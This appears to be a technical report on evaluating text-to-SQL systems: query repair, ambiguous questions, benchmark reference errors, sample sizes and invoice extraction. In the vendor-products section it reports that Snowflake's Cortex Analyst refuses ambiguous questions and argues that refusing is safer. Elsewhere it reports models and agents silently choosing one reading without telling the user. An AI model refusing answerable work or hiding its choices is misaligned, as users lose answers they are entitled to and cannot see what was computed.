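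A model that reviews queries can break as many as it repairs. Suppose a system writes 100 queries, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the model reviews them all. If it repairs 60 percent of the wrong ones, it gains 12 correct queries, but if it also breaks 15 percent of the right ones, it loses 12, and the total is still 80. The more accurate the system is before the review, the smaller the share of right queries the model can break without lowering the total.

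Newer models are much better at repairing a query that is known to be wrong. *Why, Where, How* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on such queries, most of which contained two or more errors. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 63.6 percent of the queries with a single error. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, repaired 30.0 percent of the single-error queries and 14.1 percent of those with three or more errors.

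Lee and colleagues also tried a more guided method. Opus 4.8 first predicts the type of error, such as a wrong column. Software then hides any parts of the query that this type of error affects and has the model rewrite the query. The method compares up to four versions by running them. It raised Opus 4.8's score to 69.1 percent, even though the model had named the exact error type for only 52.7 percent of the queries.

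Because every query in that test was wrong, the scores don't measure how often Opus 4.8 would break a correct one. The scoring also ignored repeated rows, so a repaired query could count as successful even if it returned every customer five times.

A small case study suggests that false alarms are still a problem. *I-Rex* (2026), which presents its own debugging tool, gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro two short faulty queries from a quiz, in several separate conversations. The models found nearly all the real mistakes but also reported irrelevant ones in almost every conversation. The paper also warns that models do worse on deeply nested queries, or when the user is unsure whether the query is wrong, which is the position of a manager looking at a figure such as 250.

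A model can help someone who already knows that a query is faulty. In the user study *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), participants saved time when they used a model.

### Repairing long company scripts

A correct query can also return a wrong number if the data in the table is wrong. Companies fill many of their reporting tables with SQL scripts that extract data from other systems, transform it and load the result (ETL). If the wholesaler's nightly script wrote order 1 into the orders table twice, even `SELECT SUM(value) FROM orders` would return 250. *DataTrace* (2026) presents a benchmark for tracing such errors to their source, which can require logs, test results and incident reports as well as the SQL.

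*Beyond Text-to-SQL* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models repair faulty SQL scripts. The researchers work for ByteDance, whose own models were among those tested. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write scripts modelled on real company ones, then added the types of bug found in 268 faulty scripts from the company's logs. The scripts averaged more than 140 lines. In 469 cases, the model received an error message. In the other 516, the script ran but did not do what the user had asked, and the model received a description of the intended result.

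Ye and colleagues used software to convert each repaired script and the reference solution into a standard form and score the repair by whether the two had the same structure. They did not run the repaired scripts. The table shows some of the results. All five models date from 2025.

| Model | Repaired, with an error message | Repaired, script ran but was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.5% | 32.2% |
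| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5% | 23.1% |
| o3-mini | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.6% | 16.5% |

These scores are low partly because the researchers discarded every script that most of a group of leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could repair. The scoring can also reject a valid repair that differs from the reference, especially when the user's request allows several solutions. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how many everyday bugs these models could fix.

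Ye and colleagues write that every model did worse on the scripts with silent errors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini did better on them. A more lenient measure, whether the model's changes brought the script closer to the reference, supports the general point. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 68.0 percent of the cases with an error message and 43.7 percent of those without, and the other four models showed a similar or larger drop. A silent error could be anywhere in 140 lines, with no error message to give the line where the script failed.

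The most common silent bug in the benchmark, with 64 cases, was a join that dropped rows without a match. Another 55 cases involved `UNION`, which combines two lists and removes identical rows, so two separate sales of 50 can become one. In 43 cases the script used `COUNT` on a column with missing values, which counted too few rows. Only one case involved a join that repeated rows, as the wholesaler's did. Software chose which bugs to insert, so these numbers don't show how common each bug is in practice.

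Repeated attempts had mixed results. Ye and colleagues built an agent and tested it on the scripts with error messages. One model planned each change, a second edited the script and a checking tool reported any remaining errors. With Kimi-K2 as the planner, the share of repairs identical to the reference rose from 14.1 to 23.2 percent, but the share with the same structure rose only from 27.7 to 28.8 percent. The share that moved closer to the reference fell from 61.8 to 49.9 percent, because repeated edits can gradually move a script away from the original.

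Models from the same period also struggled with much shorter code. *SWE-SQL* (2025) introduced a benchmark of SQL problems that users had posted online. Queries in its PostgreSQL part average about seven lines. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), o3-mini, the best general model in the original test, solved 38.87 percent of the 530 tasks in that part. The later result for Opus 4.8 suggests that current models would do better on both benchmarks, although Lee and colleagues tested it on short queries that each contained one known error.

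## Questions with more than one correct reading

A query with no mistakes in its SQL can still mislead. If the wholesaler's manager asks for November sales, one query might add up the orders placed in November and another the goods delivered in November. Both answers are correct. If a system picks one without telling the manager, a check for faulty SQL can't detect the omission.

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) uses a request for the "average rental price per day" in a film rental database as an example of a question with more than one correct reading.

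| Film | Price | Days | Price per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | 2 | $3 |
| 2 | $6 | 6 | $1 |

One reading averages the daily prices, which gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2.00 dollars. The other divides the average price by the average number of days, which gives 6 / 4 = 1.50 dollars. This second figure is what the shop earns per day of rental (12 dollars for eight days), so longer rentals weigh more in it. The SQL differs only slightly:

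```
AVG(price / days)
AVG(price) / AVG(days)
```

On the full database, the choice of reading can reverse a ranking. Under the first reading, films rated G cost 0.668 dollars a day, more than those rated R (0.662) or PG (0.642). Under the second, G films cost 0.597 dollars a day, less than those rated R (0.616) or PG (0.600).

Xu and colleagues also cite an influential economics study, which found that the economies of countries with high public debt shrank by an average of 0.1 percent a year. The study averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so one high-debt year in one country counted as much as many in another. When other economists counted each year equally and corrected the data, they found that the same economies grew by an average of 2.2 percent a year.

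### How SpecBridge works

Most benchmarks have one reference query per question, so they can't show whether a model noticed a second reading. Xu and colleagues therefore built SpecBridge, a test made of sets of three requests that differ in a single phrase. In the film example, the phrase is "the average of each film's daily price" in one request and "average price divided by average duration" in another. The third uses "average rental price per day", which leaves the model to choose between the two calculations.

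The two specific requests show whether the model can compute each reading. If it can compute both but leaves one out of its reply to the open request, it has failed to report a choice. A company can reduce these failures by changing how its software uses the model it already has, but it might need a stronger model if the current one can't compute a reading.

The researchers took the choices from questions that models had failed in BIRD and Spider, another common text-to-SQL benchmark. Software generated new queries on 12 databases, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the requests. Two of the researchers reviewed the 307 sets that passed automatic checks and kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. They then removed 28 sets with types of choice that almost always have the same answer in BIRD and Spider, leaving 204. The examples below apply the main types of choice to the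 wholesaler.

| Open choice | Example | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| Level of averaging | Is the average order value taken over all orders, or over each customer's average? | 61 |
| Unit of counting | Does "desk sales" count item lines or orders? | 47 |
| Cutoff | With 100 "as the cutoff", does an order of exactly 100 count? | 42 |
| Missing values | Does an average discount skip orders with no recorded discount? | 29 |
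| Ties | If two customers tie for the highest sales, does the list name both? | 24 |

The remaining set concerns negation. Xu and colleagues tested two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The prompt asked for a query, a short statement of any important assumption, and SQL for any other reading the request supported. Software ran the queries and compared the results with the references. Opus 5.5, which was not tested, judged whether each explanation told the user that the request was ambiguous.

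### Models can compute more than they report

The four models answered between 80 and 98 percent of the specific requests correctly. Among the sets in which each model got both specific requests right, Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings for the open request in 58 percent, GPT-6 Sol in 48 percent, Haiku 4.5 in 31 percent and GPT-6 Luna in 15 percent.

When asked directly for the readings they had missed, the four models computed 72 to 94 percent of them correctly. In most misses, therefore, the model did not report a reading it could compute, even though the prompt had asked for alternative readings.

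The explanations only partly made up for this. The models mentioned that a second reading was possible in 38 to 70 percent of all sets, and some of those replies still gave only one of the two answers. When a model stated which reading it had used, the statement matched its SQL at least 99 percent of the time. Such a statement is useful, but a manager who reads "average of daily prices" may not realise that the figure can be calculated another way.

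Ties were the hardest type. No model returned both readings for more than one of the tie sets, probably because the choice depends on a row limit in the SQL that does not appear in the request. Models did much better with cutoffs, where the wording made the ambiguity easier to notice. Each model raised a choice that the request had already settled at most once in 204 replies.

Generating several queries usually did not produce both readings. On 55 of the sets, Xu and colleagues drew five queries from each model without asking for an explanation. The five queries covered both readings in at most 14 sets, while a single reply from Sonnet 5.5 with an explanation covered both in 34. Systems that choose among several candidate queries, such as DeepEye-SQL, may therefore never generate a query for the second reading.

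The researchers chose every open request for its ambiguity, so these results don't show how often a manager's questions are ambiguous. Each request also leaves only one choice open, while a real question can leave several.

AmbiQT, an earlier benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023), tests other kinds of ambiguity with more than 3,000 examples. It alters Spider's databases so that a question could refer, for example, to either of two columns with similar names, and checks whether a system's top five queries include both valid ones.

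Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, used questions with ambiguous wording and databases generated for the purpose. Their benchmark covers three kinds of ambiguity, which the wholesaler's manager could easily produce:

- **Scope:** "What does every warehouse stock?" could ask for each warehouse's list or only for the items they all have.
- **Attachment:** In "desks and chairs made of oak", the desks may or may not have to be oak.
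- **Vagueness:** "Who supplies the lamps?" could ask for a company or a contact person.

Xu and colleagues found a similar gap on AMBROSIA. Even when a model answered every clear version of a question correctly, it returned all the readings of the ambiguous version only 12 to 28 percent of the time. But the models could compute only about half to two thirds of the readings they missed, so failure to write the query was a bigger problem there than in SpecBridge.

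### Valid answers that BIRD marks wrong

BIRD's reference queries also reflect unstated choices between readings. Xu and colleagues identified 664 questions in its development set that left a choice open, and rewrote the reference query for the other reading wherever that reading was valid. The rewritten query gave a different answer for 156 of these questions, about a tenth of the development set.

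The researchers then gave the four models 137 questions affected by ties, counting or joins. Two of the researchers confirmed that both readings were valid for 79 of these. On those 79, the models scored 25 percent when only BIRD's reading counted as correct and 57 percent when either reading did. Of the models' 316 answers, 236 were wrong under BIRD's reading, and 99 of those matched the other reading.

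One of the questions is "Who is the tallest superhero?" BIRD's reference answer is a single name, but two heroes tie. Another question is how many patients with a normal result on a liver test are male. BIRD's answer is 1,924, which counts lab records, although only 45 patients match. Few people asking about patients would accept that figure, so this looks more like one of BIRD's annotation errors than a question with two correct readings. The result therefore probably mixes real ambiguity with some faulty references. The questions were also chosen because the second reading changes the answer, so scores on BIRD as a whole would rise much less.

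Scores also depend on the conventions used in a benchmark's reference queries. When several rows tie, BIRD's references return a single row in over 90 percent of open questions. In two older collections that Spider includes, only 21 of 247 references do. A model that always returns one row would therefore look far more accurate on BIRD than on those collections.

### What commercial products do

A system that detects more than one correct reading of a question can refuse to answer, ask the user what they meant, answer under a stated assumption, or give an answer for each reading. Documentation from three large vendors mostly describes refusals, clarifying questions and single answers.

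Cortex Analyst, Snowflake's text-to-SQL product, refuses questions that it classifies as ambiguous. Snowflake (2024) gives the example "What was the best product last year?", which is unclear if a company measures "best" in several ways. Snowflake argues that refusing is better than giving a potentially misleading answer. Cortex Analyst instead suggests similar questions that it can answer. Examples in Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API* include "which company had the most revenue?" and "which company placed the most orders?"

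A reply from Cortex Analyst contains either a query or such suggestions. The sample reply with a query begins "We interpreted your question as ...", so the user can see which reading it chose. Refusing to answer keeps the software from choosing a reading without telling the user, but the user then has to ask again, and the software must first recognise the ambiguity.

Cortex Agents is a broader Snowflake product that can use Cortex Analyst as a tool. According to *Cortex Agents*, an agent can resolve a vague question itself while planning or ask the user to clarify. If it resolves the question without telling the user, the user may not know which reading it chose.

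Other products depend more on the people who set them up. One is Genie, a similar product from the data company Databricks. According to Databricks' *Curate an effective Genie Agent*, if Genie should ask for clarification in a particular case, whoever sets it up has to write an instruction specifying when to ask, which details must be present and what to ask. The guide's example is a question about sales performance that gives no period or sales channel.

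Microsoft's *Best practices for configuring your data agent* recommends defining terms such as "fiscal year" and "sales" in advance. The rephrasing step that Microsoft describes for its Fabric data agent could also pick one reading of an ambiguous question before the user sees anything. *Power BI Copilot AI instructions and dealing with ambiguity* (2025), which covers another Microsoft product, offers a stricter instruction that tells the assistant to return no result and ask which measure the user wants unless they give its exact name.

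Written rules, like the definitions in a semantic layer, only help with choices that someone foresaw. A company may define "sales" but never decide whether a top-ten list should include ties. A rule can also introduce a choice that the user doesn't know about. An example in Snowflake's *Custom instructions in Cortex Analyst* limits a query to the last year whenever the user gives no date. Under that rule, a manager who asks for total sales would get the figure for the last twelve months. Wang, Richards and colleagues, in *Best Practices for Building Cortex Agents*, suggest a similar default of three months. These defaults can be useful, but the answer has to state the period.

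### Asking a question or returning every answer

A clarifying question wastes the user's time if every reading gives the same result. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes a system that runs a query for each reading and removes unnecessary ones. If ambiguity remains, the system asks a question that shows how the results differ. A manager could then choose, for example, between a result of 150 by order date and one of 100 by delivery date. *AskWise* (2026) also checks whether a choice affects the output before asking about it.

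Once the software has both results, it can show them. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has a model return up to five readings, each with its answer, and suggests that clarifying questions may suit requests with more than five. A request can easily exceed that limit, since three independent two-way choices give eight readings.

The method that Xu and colleagues propose, called decide-then-answer, works in three steps:

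1. One model call lists the possible readings and writes each one out as a complete request.
2. If there is only one reading, a second call answers it. Otherwise, a separate call answers each reading, up to four.
3. Software runs the queries, drops any that fail and shows identical results only once. The user sees one main answer, with the others as alternatives.

The researchers compared the method with three alternatives. The first gives a single answer. The second is AMBROSIA's own prompt, which lets a model return several queries in one reply. The third is *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), which lists the readings and answers each but has no step for clear questions. The table combines the results for Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

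| Method | All readings returned, SpecBridge | All readings returned, AMBROSIA | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0% | 9% | 1 |
| AMBROSIA's prompt | 50% | 24% | 1 |
| *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* | 20% | 47% | 5.3 to 8.0 |
| Decide-then-answer | 63% | 38% | 2.5 to 3.1 |

Decide-then-answer beat giving a single answer by 63 points on SpecBridge and 29 on AMBROSIA, without a measurable loss of precision on clear requests. Much of that gain comes simply from allowing more than one query. The gain over AMBROSIA's prompt is about 13 points on SpecBridge and 14 on AMBROSIA. The older method found more readings on AMBROSIA, but its precision on clear questions was 19 points lower.

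Xu and colleagues also simulated conversations with a user who had one reading in mind and stated it in a second message if the first reply did not show it. On AMBROSIA questions, decide-then-answer needed 35 fewer user messages per 100 requests than asking for clarification. Only 20 of every 100 of these questions were ambiguous, so at least 15 of the clarifying questions must have been about requests that were already clear. On SpecBridge, decide-then-answer needed about 41 fewer messages per 100 requests.

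Fewer messages may not mean less work, because the user has more to read. SpecBridge's first step also wrongly found an open choice in 10 to 14 percent of the specific requests. The simulated user always recognised the right reading, but a busy manager might read only the main answer and miss the alternatives. The researchers have not yet tested the method with real analysts. They also reconstructed the single-answer and clarifying-question approaches from product documentation, so the comparison does not measure the actual products.

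If the manager chooses a reading, the system still has to put that choice into a query. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Adding one clause to the original request gave the right result 80.7 percent of the time, about as often as a request that was specific from the start. Having a model rewrite the request and the choice as a new question was 10.5 percentage points less accurate. The rewritten question usually kept the chosen reading but lost something else, such as a formula or a column.

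## How SQL accuracy is scored and how far the scores can be trusted

For N questions, the formula for execution accuracy is:

execution accuracy = (match₁ + match₂ + ... + match_N) / N

A generated query scores 1 if it returns the same table as the reference query, and 0 if it doesn't. A system that returns the reference result for 410 of 500 questions therefore scores 82 percent. The score is based only on whether the results match, not on whether the query answers the question, so a wrong query can score 1 if its result happens to match, and a correct one can score 0 if the reference is faulty.

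### Different queries with the same result

Suppose the wholesaler's manager asks how much a customer spends per order on average. The reference query adds up the item prices in each order and averages the totals. The generated query averages the item prices instead. In the test database, the customer has placed two orders with one item each, so both queries return the same number.

| order_id | item | price |
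|---|---|---|
| 7 | desk | 100 |
| 8 | chair | 50 |

Both queries return 75, so the generated query counts as correct. If order 7 also contained a lamp for 30, the order totals would be 130 and 50, which average 90, but the average item price would be 60.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, describe the same mistake in a question about book orders. They trained a model by rewarding it for matching results, and used a program called VeriEQL to check whether the rewarded queries were equivalent to the references. It found that 32.8 percent of the rewarded queries were not. This figure doesn't measure how often such queries would mislead a company, because two queries may differ only on data the company never has. The researchers wrote the post with Thinking Machines, which sells the training service they used.

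### Counting repeated rows

BIRD's official program compares query results as sets, which ignores repeated rows. One stricter rule compares them as "bags", in which repetitions count. DeepEye-SQL's score fell by about six points when Zhou and Lin applied this rule.

The stricter rule can also reject a correct answer. Suppose the manager asks which customers bought a desk, and one customer, Anna, bought two on separate orders. A reference query without `DISTINCT` lists Anna twice, so a generated query that lists her once fails the comparison even though it answers the manager's question.

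### Testing on several databases

Another remedy is to run both queries on several databases, called a test suite, and accept the generated query only if the results agree on all of them. Adding a database can lower a system's score but never raise it. In the average-order example, a second database with a two-item order would expose the mistake.

*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents software that builds such databases automatically. It starts from the reference query's plan, the sequence of operations a database would carry out to answer it. For each operation, the software works out which cases need testing, such as a row that finds no partner in a join, a row that fails a filter or a missing value. A solver, a program that searches for values meeting a list of conditions, then fills the tables. If the reference query and the query being tested return different results,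 the developer can look at the database that exposed the difference.

In one example, the task is to count the schools in Amador County. The reference query uses `COUNT(School)`, which counts names, and the generated query uses `COUNT(CDSCode)`, which counts school codes.

| CDSCode | School | County |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amador High | Amador |
| 2 | (missing) | Amador |
| 3 | Pioneer Elementary | Amador |

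The reference returns 2 because `COUNT` skips missing values, while the generated query returns 3. The queries do differ, so the test suite marks the generated one wrong. But 3 is the better answer for someone who wants to know how many schools there are, and an expert reading both queries would probably prefer the generated one. Testing on more databases makes the comparison with the reference more thorough, but it doesn't show when the reference itself is wrong.

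A test suite can also reject a query because it fails on data that cannot occur. If the wholesaler's software never saves an order without a customer, it doesn't matter how a query treats such an order. ParSEval lets developers declare rules such as "every customer number in the orders table must exist in the customers table". But if the real data breaks a declared rule, the test will miss the errors a query makes on that data.

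### An audit of the reference queries

All of these methods depend on the reference query. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked the reference queries in two benchmarks, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow. BIRD Mini-Dev has 498 distinct questions that BIRD's creators selected from the development set. Spider 2.0-Snow has longer queries on databases hosted by Snowflake. Its creators had published reference queries for only 121 of its 547 questions, so the audit covered those.

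The audit had three stages:

1. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 examined each question. It ran up to 30 queries of its own to test parts of the reference and then wrote a report.
2. Two researchers independently checked every question that the agent had flagged. When they disagreed, all four members of the team discussed the case.
3. The researchers looked for the same faults in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added faults that SQL experts from a team called Arcwise had found earlier.

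The researchers found faults in 263 of the 498 BIRD questions (52.8 percent) and 76 of the 121 Spider questions (62.8 percent). The agent could not have done this alone, because the researchers rejected 46 of its 274 flags on BIRD, and it missed 23 of the 161 faulty questions on Arcwise's list.

Some questions have more than one kind of fault, so the counts in the table add up to more than these totals.

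| Fault | Example | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | The question excludes the boundary values, but `BETWEEN` includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or schema | An event's budget fills several rows, but the query doesn't add them up | 152 | 44 |
| The query relies on wrong subject knowledge | A question about grades 1 to 12 uses enrolment figures that include kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
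| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

Language models make several of these mistakes too. In four Spider questions, the reference query leaves out nearly all of the last day's records, as the earlier query for orders up to 30 November did. In four others, an operation such as a join repeats rows, as in the wholesaler's total of 250.

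The 52.8 percent fault rate counts unclear questions and inaccurate hints as well as wrong answers, so it is not the share of BIRD's answers that are wrong. The same research group later released two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. According to *ReViSQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the version that corrects only the reference queries changes 80 of them, or 16.1 percent. The version that also corrects questions and hints changes 132 queries, or 26.5 percent.

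In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They traced more than two thirds of the apparent failures they examined on Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, KaggleDBQA, to flawed references.

### Sixteen systems on corrected questions

To see whether the faults affect rankings, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 reference queries, 17 hints and the wording of 19 questions. For six questions, they also added rows to the databases because a wrong query would otherwise have returned the right result. For example, one question asks for the slowest lap in a race, but the database stores lap times as text, which puts an 11-minute lap before a 2-minute one when sorted. No lap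 in the data was long enough to reveal the problem, so they added one.

They then ran all 16 open-source systems from BIRD's public ranking that they could reproduce, on both the original and the corrected questions. The relative change in scores ranged from −7 to +31 percent. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Original rank | Corrected rank | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) | 62% to 81% |
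| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 | up 29% in relative terms |
| GSR | 4 | 13 | up 3% in relative terms |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 | down |

CHESS's score rose partly because some of its correct answers had been marked wrong. On 12 questions, correcting only the reference query was enough for its answer to be marked right. In five of those, the original reference query counted the same thing more than once because it lacked `DISTINCT`.

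A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. The rankings of the 16 systems on the original and corrected questions had a correlation of 0.32. With so few systems, the true relation could be anything from none to fairly strong.

The sample is also small, so a score of 62 out of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and another 100 questions could have moved different systems up or down the ranking. A gain of 19 points is harder to attribute to chance than a change of a few places in the middle of the ranking. The systems come from the August 2025 ranking, so the results are weak evidence of which current product is best.

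The Spider figure is also out of date. Jin and Zhu used the reference queries as they stood on 20 August 2025, and Spider's creators updated them on 29 October, so the current fault rate may be lower than 62.8 percent.

### What the silent divergence rate measures

In *ESQ-Bench*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tried to measure how often execution accuracy accepts a wrong query. Their benchmark has 550 questions about six artificial company databases that run on Oracle, a common commercial database system. The questions fall into three tiers, with databases ranging from 10 tables to more than 160.

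They say that a query shows "silent divergence" if it matches the reference result on the test database but fails one of two further checks. Either its result also matches that of a plausible wrong query prepared in advance, or it breaks a stated rule, such as how to treat missing values, on a second database built to test that rule. The rate is:

silent divergence rate = matching queries that diverge / all matching queries

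This number would be useful, but the published rates of more than 90 percent come from an automatic version that measures something else. Because the wrong queries and extra databases were not all ready, that version counts any query whose results match the reference but whose SQL still differs from it after simple clean-up. It treats `WHERE value > 100` as different from `WHERE 100 < value`, although the two always return the same rows.

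| Tier | Matching queries from GPT-4o | With different SQL | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 69 | 92.0% |
| 2 | 117 | 107 | 91.5% |
| 3 | 115 | 114 | 99.1% |

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the high rate in the first tier mostly reflects differences in how the SQL is written. When they applied a formal check to four questions designed to expose missing-value errors, they found no divergence. The results therefore show that models rarely write a query the way a benchmark's creators did, not that nine in ten accepted queries are wrong.

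The benchmark provides more information about another scoring choice, whether to count queries that fail to run. The next table shows results for GPT-4o, an older model, on the 227 third-tier questions.

| GPT-4o received | Queries that ran | Correct, of those that ran | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema information | 201 | 57.2% | 50.7% |
| No schema information | 117 | 77.8% | 40.1% |

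Without the schema, the model guessed table names, and many of its queries failed immediately. The queries that ran were mostly for easy questions, so scoring only those makes the worse setup look 20 points better. On all 550 questions, with failures counted as wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.9 percent and GPT-4o scored 55.8 percent.

### Public scores in 2026

Google reported in June 2026 that its own system scored 80.04 percent on BIRD, compared with about 72.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. By late August, the top score on BIRD's leaderboard was 82 percent, Zhu and colleagues report. BIRD also has a separate track for single models, which excludes systems that combine several components, according to Google Cloud. Scores from the two lists are not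 directly comparable.

At the end of May, a system called Native mini led XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow with 90.31 percent, followed by a system from AT&T and RelationalAI with 86.28 percent.

If the reference result is wrong for a share *e* of the questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores 1 − *e*. A system can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the reference. If all 80 changes to BIRD Mini-Dev's queries affect the result, a perfect system would score about 84 percent on the original version. The leaderboard uses a different, hidden set of questions, so 84 percent is only a rough guide to what a perfect system would score there. Still, a rise from 80 to 85 percent on BIRD may come from improved SQL or from matching more of BIRD's wrong answers.

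Models can learn those mistakes from BIRD's training questions. In *ReViSQL*, Zhu and colleagues found faults in 61.1 percent of the roughly 2,500 questions they sampled. The training queries often leave `DISTINCT` out of a count, and models trained on them do the same. This omission accounted for 23 percent of the failures in testing. Training on corrected questions raised accuracy by 8.2 to 13.9 percent.

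Scores are higher when the test questions are corrected too. Their best model in March 2026 scored 93.2 percent on the version of BIRD Mini-Dev with corrected queries. In August a newer model scored 91.37 percent with a single attempt and 92.97 percent when it took the most common result of 16 attempts. Both papers compare these results with a human score of 92.96 percent and conclude that the models have reached human level. The human score comes from BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, in which data engineers and database students answered uncorrected questions, so it is a loose standard of comparison. The newer model's lead of 0.01 points is also less than one answer on a test of 498 questions.

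Spider's scores are harder to explain. If every fault in the audit changed the result, a perfect system would score 37.2 percent, far below 90.31. Many faults probably don't prevent a system from matching the reference result, for example when a question has two readings and the system picks the same one as the reference. The October 2025 update may have removed other faults, and the 426 questions outside the audit may have fewer. Development teams can also adjust their systems to the benchmark, because XLANG Lab has published the expected answers to all the questions for self-testing. The leaderboard doesn't show how much each of these factors contributes to the scores.

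High scores on one benchmark do not carry over to others. ReFoRCE scored 62.89 percent on Spider with o3, but only 11.4 percent on BEAVER's private data warehouses with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model that reached 93.2 percent on corrected BIRD questions scored 55.6 percent on Spider 2.0-Snow. Su, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic-SQL Revisited* that published scores are hard to compare even on one benchmark, because they often come from different models and test procedures.

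### Measuring accuracy on a company's own data

A company can avoid many of these problems by testing a system on its own questions. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) describes free IBM software for doing this. The company supplies questions, reference queries, a connection to its database and the SQL that each system generated. The software runs both sets of queries, counts failures and timeouts as wrong, and calculates more than a dozen measures. Four of them compare the query results, and each has a weakness that could affect the wholesaler.

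| Measure | Accepts a query if | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | The results match exactly | Rejects a customer list that adds customer numbers to the names |
| Non-empty | The results match and contain rows | Gives no credit for a correct empty list |
| Subset, non-empty | The results match apart from missing or extra columns | Accepts a list of customers without the sales totals the manager asked for |
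| BIRD's rule | The results contain the same set of rows | Accepts a list that names every customer five times |

The wholesaler can look at cases where the measures give different results. If a query fails execution accuracy but passes the subset measure, the rows are probably right and only the columns differ. The toolkit can also use a language model to judge each answer. If the model accepts a query that execution accuracy rejects, the reference may be wrong.

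Each question can have several reference queries, and the toolkit keeps the best score. This suits questions such as "November sales", where the company accepts both order dates and delivery dates. The score does not show whether the system told the manager which date it used, so the company has to check that separately.

The reference queries need checking before anyone relies on the results. For ESQ-Bench, a second person wrote each query independently from the question and a plain description of the intended result, and disagreements led to a revision. An AI reviewer can also help. The agent in Jin and Zhu's audit cost 0.44 dollars per question on BIRD and 1.11 dollars on Spider. At those rates, a first check of 200 private questions would cost roughly 90 to 220 dollars, and someone would still need time to review the flagged queries.

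### How many questions a private test needs

Suppose a system answers 85 of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly. Another 100 questions would probably give a slightly different score. A 95 percent confidence interval shows the range of true accuracies that fit the result. With *p* for the measured accuracy and *n* for the number of questions, the usual approximation is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

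Here the square root is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 0.036. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.07, so the system's true accuracy is probably between 78 and 92 percent. The margin shrinks slowly as the test grows.

| Questions | Margin at 85 percent accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ± 12.8 points |
| 100 | ± 7.0 points |
| 200 | ± 4.9 points |
| 400 | ± 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.2 points |

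About 200 questions are enough for a general picture. A company that wants the same precision for finance and sales separately needs about 200 in each area. For small tests or scores near 100 percent, the Wilson interval is a more accurate way to calculate the margin of error. Intel's best result, 27 correct answers out of 30, has a Wilson interval of about 74 to 97 percent.

Comparing two systems takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because only the questions where one is right and the other wrong affect the difference in their scores. Suppose that out of 200 questions, system A alone is right on 20 and system B alone is right on 8. A leads by 12 questions, or 6 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval for its lead runs from about 1 to 11 points. A is probably better, but its lead could be very small.

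The formula applies only if the questions are a random sample of what employees ask. Questions the data team invents tend to use the database's own terms and are likely to be easier. The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in the reference queries. If 10 of the 200 reference queries are wrong, the score can be off by up to 5 points in either direction, and adding more questions of the same quality won't reduce that error.

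## Extracting fields from documents

A clerk can check any extracted value against the invoice, but nobody has time to check every value on hundreds of invoices. The wholesaler therefore needs to know which mistakes the system makes and how often.

Suppose Harbour Timber sends a scanned invoice with the number HT-1071, the date 03/11/2026, three line items and a total of 480 euros. The space for the purchase order number is blank.

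### From the page to the record

A scan is a picture of text. Many products first apply optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the shapes on the page into letters and digits, and then pass the text to a language model. Other systems give the picture directly to a model that can read images.

Both approaches can misread characters. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 real receipts and tickets from a collection of 10,656. It examined two models' mistakes in detail. Both had the most trouble with invoice numbers, and one confused similar digits such as 1 and 7. If a model misreads HT-1071 as HT-1077, the result still looks like an invoice number, and software that searches for duplicate numbers won't recognise a second copy of the same invoice.

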